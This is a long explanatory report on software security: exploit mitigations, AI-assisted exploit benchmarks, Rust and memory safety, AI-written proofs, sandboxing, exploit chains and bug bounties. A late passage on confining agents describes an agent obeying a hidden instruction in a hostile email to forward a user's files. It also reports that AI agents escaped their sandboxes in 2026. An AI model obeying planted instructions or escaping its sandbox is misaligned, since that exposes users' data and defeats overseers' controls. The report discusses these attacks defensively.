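A team at Apple attacked the system from 2020 to 2025. They tried to rebuild exploit chains, the series of exploits that spyware makers had used to take over real iPhones. Memory-corruption bugs are normally interchangeable, so a spyware maker who loses one to a patch can replace it with another. Apple's team could not restore any of the old chains by swapping in other bugs. They also tried newer bugs that seemed most likely to still work, but the few effects that remained were too unreliable to build an exploit on. Apple was judging its own product, but its team had five years and full knowledge of the design.

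The first public bypass came eight months after the launch. Calif, a small security company, found two bugs in macOS on April 25, 2026, and by May 1 had a working exploit on a Mac with an M5 chip, which has the same protection. The exploit worked by changing only data, without redirecting the kernel's code. Mythos Preview helped find the bugs and develop the exploit, but Calif says getting past the new mitigation took human experts.

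The exploit gives an ordinary user of the Mac administrator access. A spyware maker attacking an iPhone would first have to get in from outside, so the result doesn't refute Apple's test. But it suggests that a few experts with a good model can sometimes do in a week what Apple's team had found impractical with the bugs it tried. Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*, published after Apple had fixed the flaws in macOS 26.6, describes the defenses as a "mesh of overlapping filters" and invites others to attack an unpatched Mac with the same two bugs. *Calif MIE, Part I* (Suiche, 2026) reports that an agent running the Chinese model Kimi K3 tried to exploit one of the bugs. After five days it could write to kernel memory, but its attempt to become administrator made the system unstable.

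### Have mitigations raised attackers' costs?

In 2019, Matt Miller, a Microsoft security engineer, reported that the company was fixing more flaws each year while known attacks on them had fallen, and he credited mitigations with much of the decline. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because automatic updates spread over the same period and attackers may have moved to stolen passwords or become better at hiding.

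The share of flaws that attackers exploit is an even less reliable measure. By KBY's count, it fell from about 2% of Microsoft's flaws in 2025 to 0.4% in the first eleven months of 2026, mainly because AI had found many more flaws.

Prices are more direct evidence. Zerodium, a broker that bought exploits and sold them to governments, offered $1 million in 2015 for a way to take over an iPhone remotely, and $2 million in 2019 for one that needed no action from the user. In 2024 a rival, Crowdfense, was offering $5 million to $7 million. Attacks on phones have clearly become expensive, and mitigations are a plausible part of the reason. However, these are advertised offers, and actual sale prices are mostly secret. Later in 2019, Zerodium also began offering more for Android exploits than for iPhone ones, and its founder said the market was flooded with iPhone exploits. Prices may also have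 risen because more governments were buying, and not only because exploits became harder to develop.

An experiment can separate these effects by holding the bugs constant. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) gave AI agents 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's V8 JavaScript engine, and the Linux kernel. The agents had two hours to exploit each flaw with the main mitigations switched off. The researchers then switched the mitigations on and reran every task that an agent had solved.

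| Model | Solved with mitigations off | Solved again with them on | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 6% |
| Four other models, combined | 38 | 0 | 0% |

Mitigations that are mostly decades old still stopped 71% of the best model's exploits. But stronger models got more of their exploits past the mitigations, and the models tested date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. Each agent had a single timed attempt, which probably makes the defenses look better than they would against a patient attacker. The tests varied only two protections per type of target and did not include memory tagging.

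Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, argue that a test measures a different ability if it switches off a protection that real users have. They tested models on 41 V8 flaws with the engine's internal sandbox on. According to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Mythos Preview took over the V8 process in 21 of the 41 cases, while February's best models could barely write exploits even with most defenses off. Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, but Epoch AI, an independent research group, also concluded that the improvement was real.

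### Friction and hard barriers

Some mitigations make an exploit impossible without something the attacker lacks, such as a secret address. Others only make it tedious, for example by forcing the attacker to try many arrangements of memory before one works. Tedium used to be a good defense because human experts are scarce and get bored. Carlini and colleagues expect defenses that rely on "friction rather than hard barriers" to become considerably weaker against AI, because many copies of a model can work through the tedious steps quickly. They expect non-executable memory and randomization of the kernel's address to remain important.

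Whether a mitigation is friction or a hard barrier can depend on its parameters. Randomization with 16 unknown bits is friction, since guessing defeats it in 216 seconds, while 40 unknown bits rule out guessing. An attacker may also get past a hard barrier by using a second bug. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview chained two to four Linux flaws, for example using one to find where the kernel was in memory and another to overwrite it. If AI also makes suitable second bugs easy to find, whether even a hard barrier holds will depend on how much searching the attacker can do.

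So far, mitigations have worked better against remote attackers than against those already running code on the machine. Mythos Preview found many Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's layered defenses. All the model's successful Linux exploits started from a program already running on the machine, where an attacker has far more ways to read memory and try again.

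*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) partly answers the more dramatic claims. It points out that FreeBSD is an easy target and describes an attempt on a hardened Linux kernel, where an agent kept trying to refill a freed piece of memory with objects that the kernel stores elsewhere. The agent made progress only after a human expert told it which kind of object to use. The paper concludes that complex flaws still need human expertise at critical steps. Its claim that FreeBSD ships without canaries is wrong, since the kernel has them in functions with character arrays, but the error doesn't affect the Linux example.

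A month later, Shehada and Qian (2026) showed in *Aftershock* how much agents can do without such help. They gave publicly available models the published fixes for 152 Linux flaws and asked them to attack Android from an ordinary app. The agents triggered 38 of the flaws and turned 17 into exploits that gave full control of a virtual phone with kernel address randomization and control-flow integrity enabled. When exploits were adapted to real Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, 12 of 14 trials succeeded. The median exploit took 14.3 hours of agent time and cost $321.

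That figure isn't comparable with the millions brokers offer. Shehada and Qian's agents started from known flaws and an app already on the phone, while brokers want unknown flaws and a way in from outside. We probably can't learn much about memory tagging from these results either, since Google had offered it only to users who opted in to a programme for people at high risk. But breaking out of an app into the kernel is a necessary step in an expensive exploit chain, and it used to take a specialist.

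## Memory-safe languages and the falling cost of proof

A memory-safe language prevents most of the bugs that exploit mitigations are meant to contain. Either the compiler rejects the faulty code, or the running program stops before the error can do damage. This deals with a whole class of bug at once, including those nobody has found. (The nearest equivalent for an AI model is probably to leave dangerous knowledge out of its training data.)

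### How a language rules out a class of bug

Most memory-safety bugs are either overflows or use-after-free bugs. Bounds checks prevent overflows by comparing every index with the array's stored length, so a request for item 20 of a 16-item array stops the program. An attacker may be able to crash the program this way, but can't take it over.

Garbage collection prevents use-after-free bugs. Programmers who use Java, Python or JavaScript never free memory themselves. A collector finds data that the program can no longer reach and reuses only that space. Garbage collection takes extra time and memory and can cause pauses, which is one reason developers kept writing operating systems and browsers in C and C++.

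Rust, which reached version 1.0 in 2015, gives similar protection without a collector. Its compiler enforces rules about who may use each piece of data:

- Every piece of data has one owner. When the owner goes out of use, the program frees the data, exactly once.
- Other code can borrow the data through a reference. At any moment there can be many references that only read it, or a single one that can change it.
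- No reference may outlast the data it refers to.

A Rust compiler would reject the equivalent of this program:

```
names = list("Ada", "Grace")
first = borrow names[0]     // refers to memory inside the list
append(names, "Edsger")     // rejected: "first" is still in use
print(first)
```

If the list has no spare room, appending a name means copying the list to a bigger block of memory and freeing the old one. "first" would then refer to freed memory. A C++ compiler accepts the equivalent code, which may work for years until a name is appended to a full list. Rust's compiler rejects the code, so the programmer has to either print the name before appending or make a copy of it. This check happens before the program runs, so it doesn't slow the program down.

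### Unsafe code and the bugs that remain

The rules are too strict for some necessary jobs, such as controlling hardware or calling a C library. A programmer can mark the code for these jobs as "unsafe". The security company OpenZeppelin lists five extra actions that this permits, including following a raw pointer (an address that the compiler hasn't checked). The other rules still apply inside the block. Programmers usually wrap unsafe code in a function that safe code shouldn't be able to misuse.

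The wrappers are sometimes wrong. *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* (2024) found errors in 37 libraries that call code in other languages, including one that the Rust project maintains. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes flaws that Microsoft's AI scanner found in the standard library, which nearly every Rust program uses. Some let a program with no unsafe code of its own cause memory errors, for example because the library relied on code supplied by the program to behave correctly.

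The Rust compiler has errors too. A flaw reported in October 2026 had let safe code read freed memory for 11 years (Owen, 2026, *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means*). In December, Anthropic asked Claude to prove that safe Rust was safe and got dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program that exploited a seven-year-old hole (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*). The Rust project thinks that exploiting the 11-year-old flaw requires deliberately hostile code. Such holes therefore matter most to people who run strangers' Rust code and rely on the compiler to contain it.

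Raw counts of published flaws make Rust look worse than it is. In *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, Kobzol (2026) points out that the two communities treat potential memory errors differently. Rust developers consider a library flawed if any safe program could use it to corrupt memory, even if no real program does. In C, a caller can misuse almost any function, so the caller normally gets the blame.

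Memory-safe languages do little to prevent logic errors. In April 2026, Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, disclosed 44 vulnerabilities in a Rust rewrite of the standard Unix command-line tools. None involved memory corruption, according to corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch*. The largest group had the same kind of flaw that Schell's team exploited in Multics in the 1970s, in which a user changes a request after the system has checked it. For example, the rewritten "install" command deleted an old file and then created a new one under the same name. Between those two steps, an attacker could use that name for a link to the system's password file, and "install" would overwrite the password file.

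The rewrite had also lost some of the knowledge built into the old tools. The original treats "kill -1" with no process named as an incomplete command, but the new version treated it as a command to kill every process visible to it. Canonical kept the original C versions of "cp", "mv" and "rm" in its next release. But the C tools have had buffer overflows and similar flaws throughout the past five years, and the audit found none in the Rust versions.

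### The Android figures

The best evidence from a large system comes from Android. Google counted 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 memory-safety vulnerabilities fell below 20% of Android's total for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70%.

Rust can't have caused all of this decline. The count had already dropped to 85 by 2022, when Google's own programmers were still adding far more C++ than Rust to Android. Some of the early decline probably came from writing more of the new code in Java and Kotlin, which are also memory-safe, and from better testing and mitigations.

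Comparing flaws per line isolates Rust's effect better. Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Its historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. The ratio is 5,000, which Google reports more cautiously as "more than 1000x". A rate based on one flaw is uncertain, but even if the expected number were five or six, the ratio would still be about 900.

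The comparison is somewhat unfair to C and C++, because researchers have had far longer to search that code and Google chose which components to write in Rust. A new component with a clean boundary may be easier to get right than an old video decoder in any language. But even if these differences exaggerated the ratio tenfold, Rust code would still have about a hundredth as many flaws per line as C and C++ code.

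Unsafe code doesn't seem to undo the benefit. About 4% of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines, is inside unsafe blocks. If those lines were as error-prone as C, they would contain about 200 flaws, but Google has found one. Vander Stoep isn't sure why, but suggests that programmers check unsafe blocks with extra care and that the small wrappers are easy to reason about.

That one flaw, CVE-2025-48530, was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library for AVIF images. Google fixed it before any public release. It would have been impossible to exploit on phones with Android's default memory allocator, which puts an inaccessible region after each large block, so the overflow caused a crash. The crash report didn't clearly identify the overflow as the cause, which slowed the investigation. Some manufacturers use other allocators, so this mitigation would have protected most phones, but not necessarily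 all, from a bug that the language hadn't prevented.

Google also found that its programmers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size, and that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. Many of the same people wrote both, so the differences aren't simply due to Google's Rust programmers being better. But they chose which language to use for each job, so some of the fourfold difference may have arisen because Rust was used for easier jobs. Even a much smaller advantage would matter commercially, since verified kernels failed in the market partly because they made every change slower.

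### Why changing only the new code works

Android still contains a great deal of C and C++, and rewriting it all would have taken many years. Google mostly left the old code alone and used safe languages for new code. This reduced flaws faster than one might expect, because code that nobody changes much has fewer flaws each year as people find and fix them. In 2024, Google estimated that five-year-old code had 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code.

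Suppose the factor is four, and a company has added the same amount of C++ every year for 15 years. The remaining flaws are then spread very unevenly:

| Age of the code | Share of lines | Share of remaining flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 33% | 76% |
| 5–10 years | 33% | 19% |
| 10–15 years | 33% | 5% |

Rewriting the oldest third would remove only 5% of the flaws. If the company leaves the old code alone and writes new code in a safe language, three-quarters of the memory-safety flaws will be gone after five years, even though three-quarters of its code will still be C++. If it kept writing new code in C++, new flaws would replace the old ones about as fast as people fixed them.

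This model holds only if someone keeps looking for flaws and the fixes get installed. The rate also reflects how well people could search before 2025. The 17-year-old FreeBSD bug that Claude Mythos Preview found was in the kind of code that, under this model, should be nearly free of flaws. If AI makes even the hardest remaining flaws easy to find, old code becomes more dangerous until someone fixes or replaces it. The same AI models have also made replacing it much cheaper.

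### AI-assisted rewrites

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, is the most prominent case. Its developers wrote it in Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Anthropic bought the company that develops Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) lists several use-after-free bugs in the Zig version. In one, which closely resembles the list example above, a user's code made a table grow and move while Bun still held pointers into it.

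In May 2026, Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once. One copy translated each file, then at least two others, which saw only the result, looked for mistakes. The agents then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, followed by the failing tests, until Bun's existing test suite passed on every platform. The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at list price. Sumner estimates that the work would have taken three engineers who knew the code a year, and that they would never have been given the time.

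Most public evidence about the translated code's security comes from Bun itself. By July, the team had fixed 19 errors that the translation introduced. They had also completed 11 rounds of AI security review and run Bun's parsers, the parts that read files and code, on random input 100 billion times, which led to about 15 fixes. In one case, the translation copied a bug from the Zig code that could write past the end of an array, but Rust's bounds check turned it into a crash.

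Other findings are less reassuring. *Security hardening and resolver cleanup* (2026), a log of changes to Bun, lists fixes for 36 security issues two days after Sumner merged the new code. Some of these issues were probably in the Zig version too, since the translation was deliberately literal. According to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), a user reported the same week that an ordinary "safe" function could return a reference to freed memory. The proposed fix was to label the function unsafe, which warns programmers about the danger but doesn't remove it. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI generated later that month, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and concluded that about 9,300 could be removed. In July there were still around 13,000, covering about 4% of the code.

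Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asked why anyone should trust a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code to check a million lines that no human had reviewed. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Bun, but the objection is sound. Passing the tests is strong evidence that the new program does what the old one did in ordinary use, but weak evidence about the rare error paths where memory bugs tend to go unnoticed. The better argument for the rewrite is that the Rust compiler also checks those paths, except where they depend on unsafe code. Prisma, a database company that put the rewrite into production early, found it more reliable than the old release but warned that the unsafe code still needed auditing. The first stable release of the rewrite came out on August 20 (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*).

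Smaller rewrites are easier to check. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes using AI to help rewrite giflib, a C library that reads GIF images. Such libraries are good candidates for rewriting because they process untrusted files and other programs use them in only a few ways.

### Is AI making proof affordable?

Instead of rewriting a C library, developers can prove that it has no memory errors. Proving seL4's roughly 9,000 lines of code took about 20 person-years, and AI is now taking over much of that kind of work. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) describes an agent that writes proofs in Rocq, a program that checks every step. The agent proved 30.9% of a set of statements about test programs. It also proved 12 statements about memory-management code in a tiny part of the Linux kernel, while rival tools proved between 2 and 10.

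Kernel proofs were still hard for language models on their own in early 2026. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reported that models failed to prove a typical theorem from seL4, even after several rounds of error messages from the proof checker. Its method has a specially trained model suggest one step at a time and uses fixed rules to repair the mistakes. By July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) had reported that general coding agents such as Claude Code did better without that sort of machinery.

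Then in October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs cover the compiled code, so unlike seL4's original proof, they don't depend on the compiler being correct. They total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Nobody has to read them, because a computer checks each step.

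People do have to read the specification, which states what the proof establishes. Writing 123 specifications by hand would have been slow, so the project started from existing tests. Many open-source libraries have a fuzz harness, a short program that feeds the library random input to see if it crashes. For an image library, the harness might open, decode and close a file. Fuzzing tries this sequence on millions of files, whereas a proof can cover every possible file.

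However, the proof covers only that sequence. A real program might decode the same image twice, or request its width after closing it. *Pre-QED* (2026) criticizes specifications derived from harnesses for this limitation, and proposes having AI use a library's code and documentation to build specifications that cover every legal way of using it. Someone would still have to judge whether the AI had understood what counts as legal.

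Properties other than memory safety are harder to specify. The Rust version of "chmod", which changes file permissions, has an option that should stop it from changing the whole system at once. The option checked whether the user had typed "/", the name of the top folder, but missed "/../", which leads to the same place. A programmer who forgets this case in the code could easily forget it in the specification too, and the proof would then succeed despite the bug. seL4's specification took experts years of work, and a typical business application has no precise description of what it should do.

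Most proofs also exclude hardware. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* notes that seL4's security proofs don't cover timing channels, in which an attacker learns a secret from how long an operation takes. The weakness in Apple's first pointer signatures was of this type, and a proof about the software would not have revealed it.

The checking tools have limits and bugs too. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* explains that Kani, one of the tools in that effort, doesn't detect violations of Rust's rules on overlapping pointers, or errors caused by two parts of a program changing the same data at once. In the same work that exposed the Rust compiler's seven-year-old hole, Claude found more than 100 flaws in the Linux verifier that checks small programs before they run inside the kernel. The core of a proof checker like Rocq is much smaller and has had more scrutiny, but an AI that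 generates millions of lines of proof is more likely than a human to stumble on an error in that core.

Proof may be worth having even when it covers only part of a system. In 2013, professional attackers working for the US military's research agency took over an unmanned Boeing helicopter and could have crashed it. Engineers then rebuilt its software around seL4, putting the untrusted parts in separate compartments and leaving most of the code unverified. Boeing staff who weren't specialists in proof did most of the work. In a 2017 test, attackers got in through the camera software and an infected USB stick during a flight. They compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter kept flying safely.

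## Sandboxing and privilege separation

The helicopter's designers had planned for attackers taking over part of the system. Designers of ordinary software can do the same without proving anything. They assume that an attacker will eventually take over any complex program, so they give each one access to very little. A sandbox is an environment that enforces those limits even after an attacker controls the program.

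In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, and offered eight design principles instead. The best known, least privilege, is to give every program and user only the privileges the job requires. A photo viewer, for example, doesn't need to read email. Limiting privileges reduces the damage an error can do, and means reviewers have fewer programs to check for misuse of a particular privilege. A related principle, least common mechanism, is to minimize the mechanisms that all users share and depend on.

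Unix made least privilege difficult. It mainly distinguished between the superuser, who could do anything, and everyone else, so a program that needed one special power usually got all of them.

### Splitting OpenSSH in two

OpenSSH is software for logging in to another computer over a network. Its server needs superuser privileges to check passwords, to use the secret key that proves the server's identity, and to start a session for whoever logs in. It also has to read messages from people who haven't logged in yet. In early versions the same process did all of this, so a bug in the code that read those messages could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

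Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split the process in two. A child process handles all network traffic but has no special privileges and can see only an empty folder. A parent process, the monitor, keeps the superuser privileges and acts only on requests from the child. A password login works roughly like this:

1. The child asks the monitor for the numbers it needs to set up encryption, and for a signature that proves the server's identity. The monitor signs but never hands over the key.
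2. The child passes on the user's name, and the monitor checks that this user may log in.
3. The child passes on the password, and the monitor replies only that it is right or wrong.
4. If it is right, the child hands over the state of the connection and exits. The monitor starts a new process that has that user's privileges and no others.

The monitor accepts each request only at the proper stage and shuts down if it gets an invalid one. An attacker who takes over the child can't skip the password check, because the monitor keeps its own record of whether the login succeeded.

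Provos and colleagues examined five flaws that had let attackers become superuser, three of them without logging in. Privilege separation would have contained all five. One was in a compression library from another project, so no review of OpenSSH's own code would have found it. The result is more convincing because some of the flaws became known only after the split was in place, so nobody could have designed the split around them.

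The change was also small and made little difference to login time. It altered about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines and added about 3,000, and a typical login took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775. Counting libraries, about a third of the code still ran with special privileges. From this, Provos and colleagues estimated that the split would contain two-thirds of future bugs if bugs were spread evenly. That estimate may be too pessimistic, because an attacker can reach the privileged third only through the monitor's short list of requests. However, they also assumed that the operating system's kernel was secure. OpenSSH later made the split mandatory.

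### Chrome's renderer and broker

A browser is harder to split, because it runs programs from every site the user visits. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, by Barth, Jackson and Reis, describes the design Chrome launched with in 2008. (Chromium is the open-source project that Google builds Chrome from.) A sandboxed process called the renderer decodes images, lays out pages and runs JavaScript. A privileged process called the broker manages files, saved passwords and windows.

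To show a site's icon, for instance, the broker fetches the image and passes it to a renderer, which decodes it and returns plain pixels. A malicious image can therefore attack only the decoder inside the sandbox. When a user uploads a file, the broker gives the renderer permission to read only that file.

The operating system enforces these limits. On Linux, Chrome first cuts the renderer off from the user's files, the network and other processes. It then installs a system-call filter, a small program that checks every request the renderer makes of the kernel and rejects those not on a list. The filter also reduces the kernel code an attacker can reach. Chromium's *The Linux Sandbox* notes that the list is hard to write because it has to include every call the sandboxed code might make, including calls made by third-party libraries. If the developers leave out a call, a legitimate feature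 breaks.

Android and iOS apply the same idea to every app. Each app has its own sandbox and private storage, and it needs the user's permission to use things like the camera or contacts.

Barth and colleagues, who had worked on Chrome's design, tested it against a year of published flaws in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari. They projected that 38 of the 54 flaws that let an attacker run code would have been inside Chrome's renderer, where the sandbox would have limited the damage. The design left two large gaps. Plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox with all the user's privileges, because existing sites depended on them. And an attacker who took control of a renderer could still read the user's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in, for every site.

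### Spectre and site isolation

The second gap became urgent in January 2018, when researchers disclosed the Spectre flaws in processors. Like the attack on Apple's first pointer signatures, Spectre exploits instructions that processors run early, before knowing whether they are needed. By measuring the traces these instructions leave, a web page's JavaScript could infer data belonging to other pages in the same process. As Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov point out in *Site Isolation* (2019), the attack needs no bug in the browser, so fixing browser bugs could not stop it.

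Browser makers first made their clocks less precise and changed how they compiled JavaScript. But attackers had other ways to measure time, and the compiler changes slowed some programs by up to 15%. Google had already spent years on a different approach, giving every site its own renderer process. An attacker's page could then read its whole process without finding another site's secrets. The change took almost 450,000 lines of code, and Google turned it on for desktop users in mid-2018.

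Site isolation increased Chrome's memory use by 9–13% and the time before a page first appeared by at most 2.25%. Google accepted this overhead, removed the compiler changes and restored the precise clocks. Phones have less memory, so in 2019 Chrome for Android isolated only sites where users entered passwords, according to Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019).

Reports of bugs that let one site read another's pages fell from nine in the six months before site isolation launched to two in the six months after. The numbers are small, and researchers may have turned to other targets. In the later period they found 14 bugs that exposed another site's images or media, which site isolation doesn't protect.

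### The rule of two

Sandboxes and memory-safe languages can partly replace each other. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells programmers to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy input, an unsafe language and high privilege.

| Code | Untrustworthy input | Unsafe language | High privilege | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ image decoder in a sandbox | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rust parser in the broker | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
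| C++ code in the broker that reads Google's own signed data | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C++ network code on Windows, without a sandbox | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The guide acknowledges that the last row violates the rule. Chrome's security team focuses on rejecting new violations and removes old ones over time. The rule is crude, but a reviewer can apply it to new code without having to find a bug.

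Google has come to rely more on the language part of the rule. In 2020 its engineers studied 912 serious Chrome bugs and found that about 70% were memory-safety problems. TechSpot's *Google says 70 percent of serious security bugs are memory safety issues* reports that the engineers also thought sandboxing and site isolation were reaching their limits. Every extra process uses memory, so developers can't keep dividing a browser into smaller pieces.

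### Where containment breaks

All the sandboxes on a machine normally share one kernel, which is a large exception to the principle of least common mechanism. Lim, Eyers and colleagues (2024) note in *Securing Monolithic Kernels using Compartmentalization* that people had found more than 1,000 flaws in the Linux kernel in five years, and one can be enough to escape a sandbox. A system-call filter prevents access to much of the kernel, but it can't block the calls that the renderer needs.

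The broker is another target, because it must answer requests from renderers that an attacker may control. If a renderer showing the attacker's site asks for a bank's cookies, the broker must check its own record of which site that renderer belongs to. Chrome for Developers' *The Chromium Chronicle #5* tells programmers to assume that all other processes are "already compromised and out to trick you". Barth and colleagues found that more sandboxing would not have helped with most of the code-execution flaws on the privileged side. In 8 of 11, the browser had failed to check what it was passing to the operating system.

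Hardware can also leak data across the boundary. Site isolation works only if the processor and operating system keep processes apart, and some attacks related to Spectre can read data from other processes or the kernel. Browser makers can't prevent those attacks on their own.

Finally, a sandbox enforces whatever permissions the user has granted. A dishonest photo app with permission to read contacts can copy them all without exploiting a vulnerability. Asking users for permission more often may not help, because people who see many requests tend to approve them without reading. Saltzer and Schroeder included ease of use among their principles so that people would routinely apply protections correctly.

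### What an added link costs the attacker

One exploit is rarely enough to take over a computer through a well-sandboxed program. In Chrome, for example, an attacker needs an exploit chain that uses one flaw to take control of the renderer, another to escape the sandbox, and often a third to take control of the kernel.

Dolan-Gavitt (2026), in *Zero to Calc in Six Days*, says that before language models, a full Chrome chain took a team of four about six to nine months, or 24 to 36 person-months. Suppose a chain has three links that each take 10 person-months. Suppose also that each link works in 90% of attempts and has a 10% chance of being fixed in any month, independently of the others. (Those last two numbers are invented.)

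| Links | Person-months to build | Chance that an attack works | Average life before a fix breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 10 months |
| 2 | 20 | 81% | 5.3 months |
| 3 | 30 | 73% | 3.7 months |

Each link adds only its own work to building the chain, but a longer chain also breaks sooner, because a fix to any link disables all of it. Keeping a single exploit in use takes one person-month of work per month. Keeping a three-link chain in use takes three person-months per month if the attacker can replace just the broken link, and about eight if every fix means starting again. Two extra links therefore make the attack three to eight times as much work to sustain. This is a useful gain, but much smaller than the gain from adding two digits to a password, where each digit multiplies the attacker's work by ten. The gain also shrinks if one flaw can replace two links, as a kernel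 flaw reachable from the renderer can.

AI has reduced the effort needed to build each link. Dolan-Gavitt works for XBOW, a security company whose first AI-assisted Chrome chain took two months. In August 2026, XBOW built its next one, which combined three flaws, in six days. That is 30 to 45 times faster than the old range, although the comparison ignores the cost of computing. XBOW has a commercial interest in the story, but Google paid it $250,000 for the chain. *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Google has fixed all three flaws. *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (Ticong, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model built five chains in controlled tests in October, against targets that included Chrome, Safari, Windows and Linux.

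If AI makes every link 30 times cheaper, a three-link chain still costs three to eight times as much as a single exploit. But the chain costs much less than a single exploit did before, so the sandbox no longer keeps out attackers who were previously just short of the money or skill.

### Compared with a verified kernel

In a sandbox, the broker and the operating system's kernel act as a reference monitor, which is meant to check every attempt to access something protected. Nobody has proved either correct, and both are far too large for the methods used to verify seL4.

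In return, Chrome could protect people on the computers they already had. Under Chromium's design principles, developers should use the protections the operating system already offers rather than extend its kernel with a better security model. Lim and colleagues think that verified microkernels have stayed in niche markets because they fall short on speed, compatibility or ease of maintenance. Biggs and colleagues' study of Linux flaws also suggested that splitting up a program brings much of the benefit even without verification.

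Designers give up any assurance about attacks they haven't thought of, and even a good estimate of how hard the sandbox is to escape. Saltzer and Schroeder's example was that anyone can calculate how long it takes to try all 456,976 possible four-letter passwords, but it is very difficult to estimate how long an attacker will take to find a mistake in the software. XBOW's six days would have been hard to predict from what people knew about Chrome's sandbox a few years earlier.

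### Confining an agent and confining information

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and developers can sandbox those tools much as Chrome sandboxes a renderer. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, likens Chrome's rule of two to what he calls the "lethal trifecta" for agents: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent with all three might read a hostile email and follow its hidden instruction to forward the user's files. An agent with no way to send data out can still be fooled, but it can't forward the files.

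Sandboxing also helps when the user is the attacker. If a company blocks its agents from connecting to strangers' machines, a jailbroken agent can't carry out a break-in from the company's servers, though the user may be able to copy the code it writes and run it elsewhere. AI agents escaped their sandboxes in several incidents in 2026, so these sandboxes need testing and repair as much as a browser's does.

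Dangerous information is different because the answer itself is harmful. A compromised renderer holds little worth stealing, but a jailbroken model still has everything it learned in training. If a user learns from it how to make a pathogen more contagious, they will still know how after the company closes their account.

Saltzer and Schroeder called control over information after its release "putting strings on information". Their example was a tax adviser who needs a client's income figures but shouldn't pass them on to a company that prepares mailing lists. They knew of few computer systems that attempted such control, and none that achieved it completely. One system, ADEPT, gave each new file the highest secrecy label of any data used to make it. Such a label can stay with a file inside a computer, but it can't control what a reader remembers or writes down. To keep readers from sharing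 secrets, the military relied on severe penalties, which work only if it knows who the readers are.

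## Bug bounties, AI bug-finding and whether the supply of flaws runs out

Mitigations and sandboxes reduce what an attacker gains from a flaw. A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws to the developer, with the aim of finding them before attackers do. This is a paid form of penetrate and patch, so Schell's objection applies directly. If new testers always find new holes, the developer can keep paying forever without the system becoming secure. Researchers have argued since 2004 about whether finding flaws leaves noticeably fewer for attackers, and AI bug-finding produced far more evidence in 2026.

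### How a bounty works

Most bounty programmes follow roughly the same steps:

1. The company publishes a scope, which lists the products outsiders may test, the methods they may use and the payment for each kind of flaw.
2. A researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately, with instructions for reproducing it.
3. The company's staff triage the report, meaning that they check whether the flaw is real, new and in scope, and how serious it is. Usually only the first person to report a flaw gets paid.
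4. The company fixes the flaw and pays for the result, however many hours the researcher spent.
5. The researcher may publish the details once the fix is out or an agreed deadline has passed.

The rules normally include a legal safe harbor, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow them. Without it, probing someone else's server can be a crime, even with good intentions. The promise has conditions. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, excludes anyone living in a country under US sanctions.

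Researchers set disclosure deadlines because companies used to leave reported flaws unfixed for months or years. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, gives developers 90 days and then publishes, whether or not there is a fix. It reported that, by mid-2019, developers had fixed about 96% of its findings in time. Publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers, so a deadline is useful mainly as a threat that researchers seldom have to carry out.

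### What companies pay, and what they get

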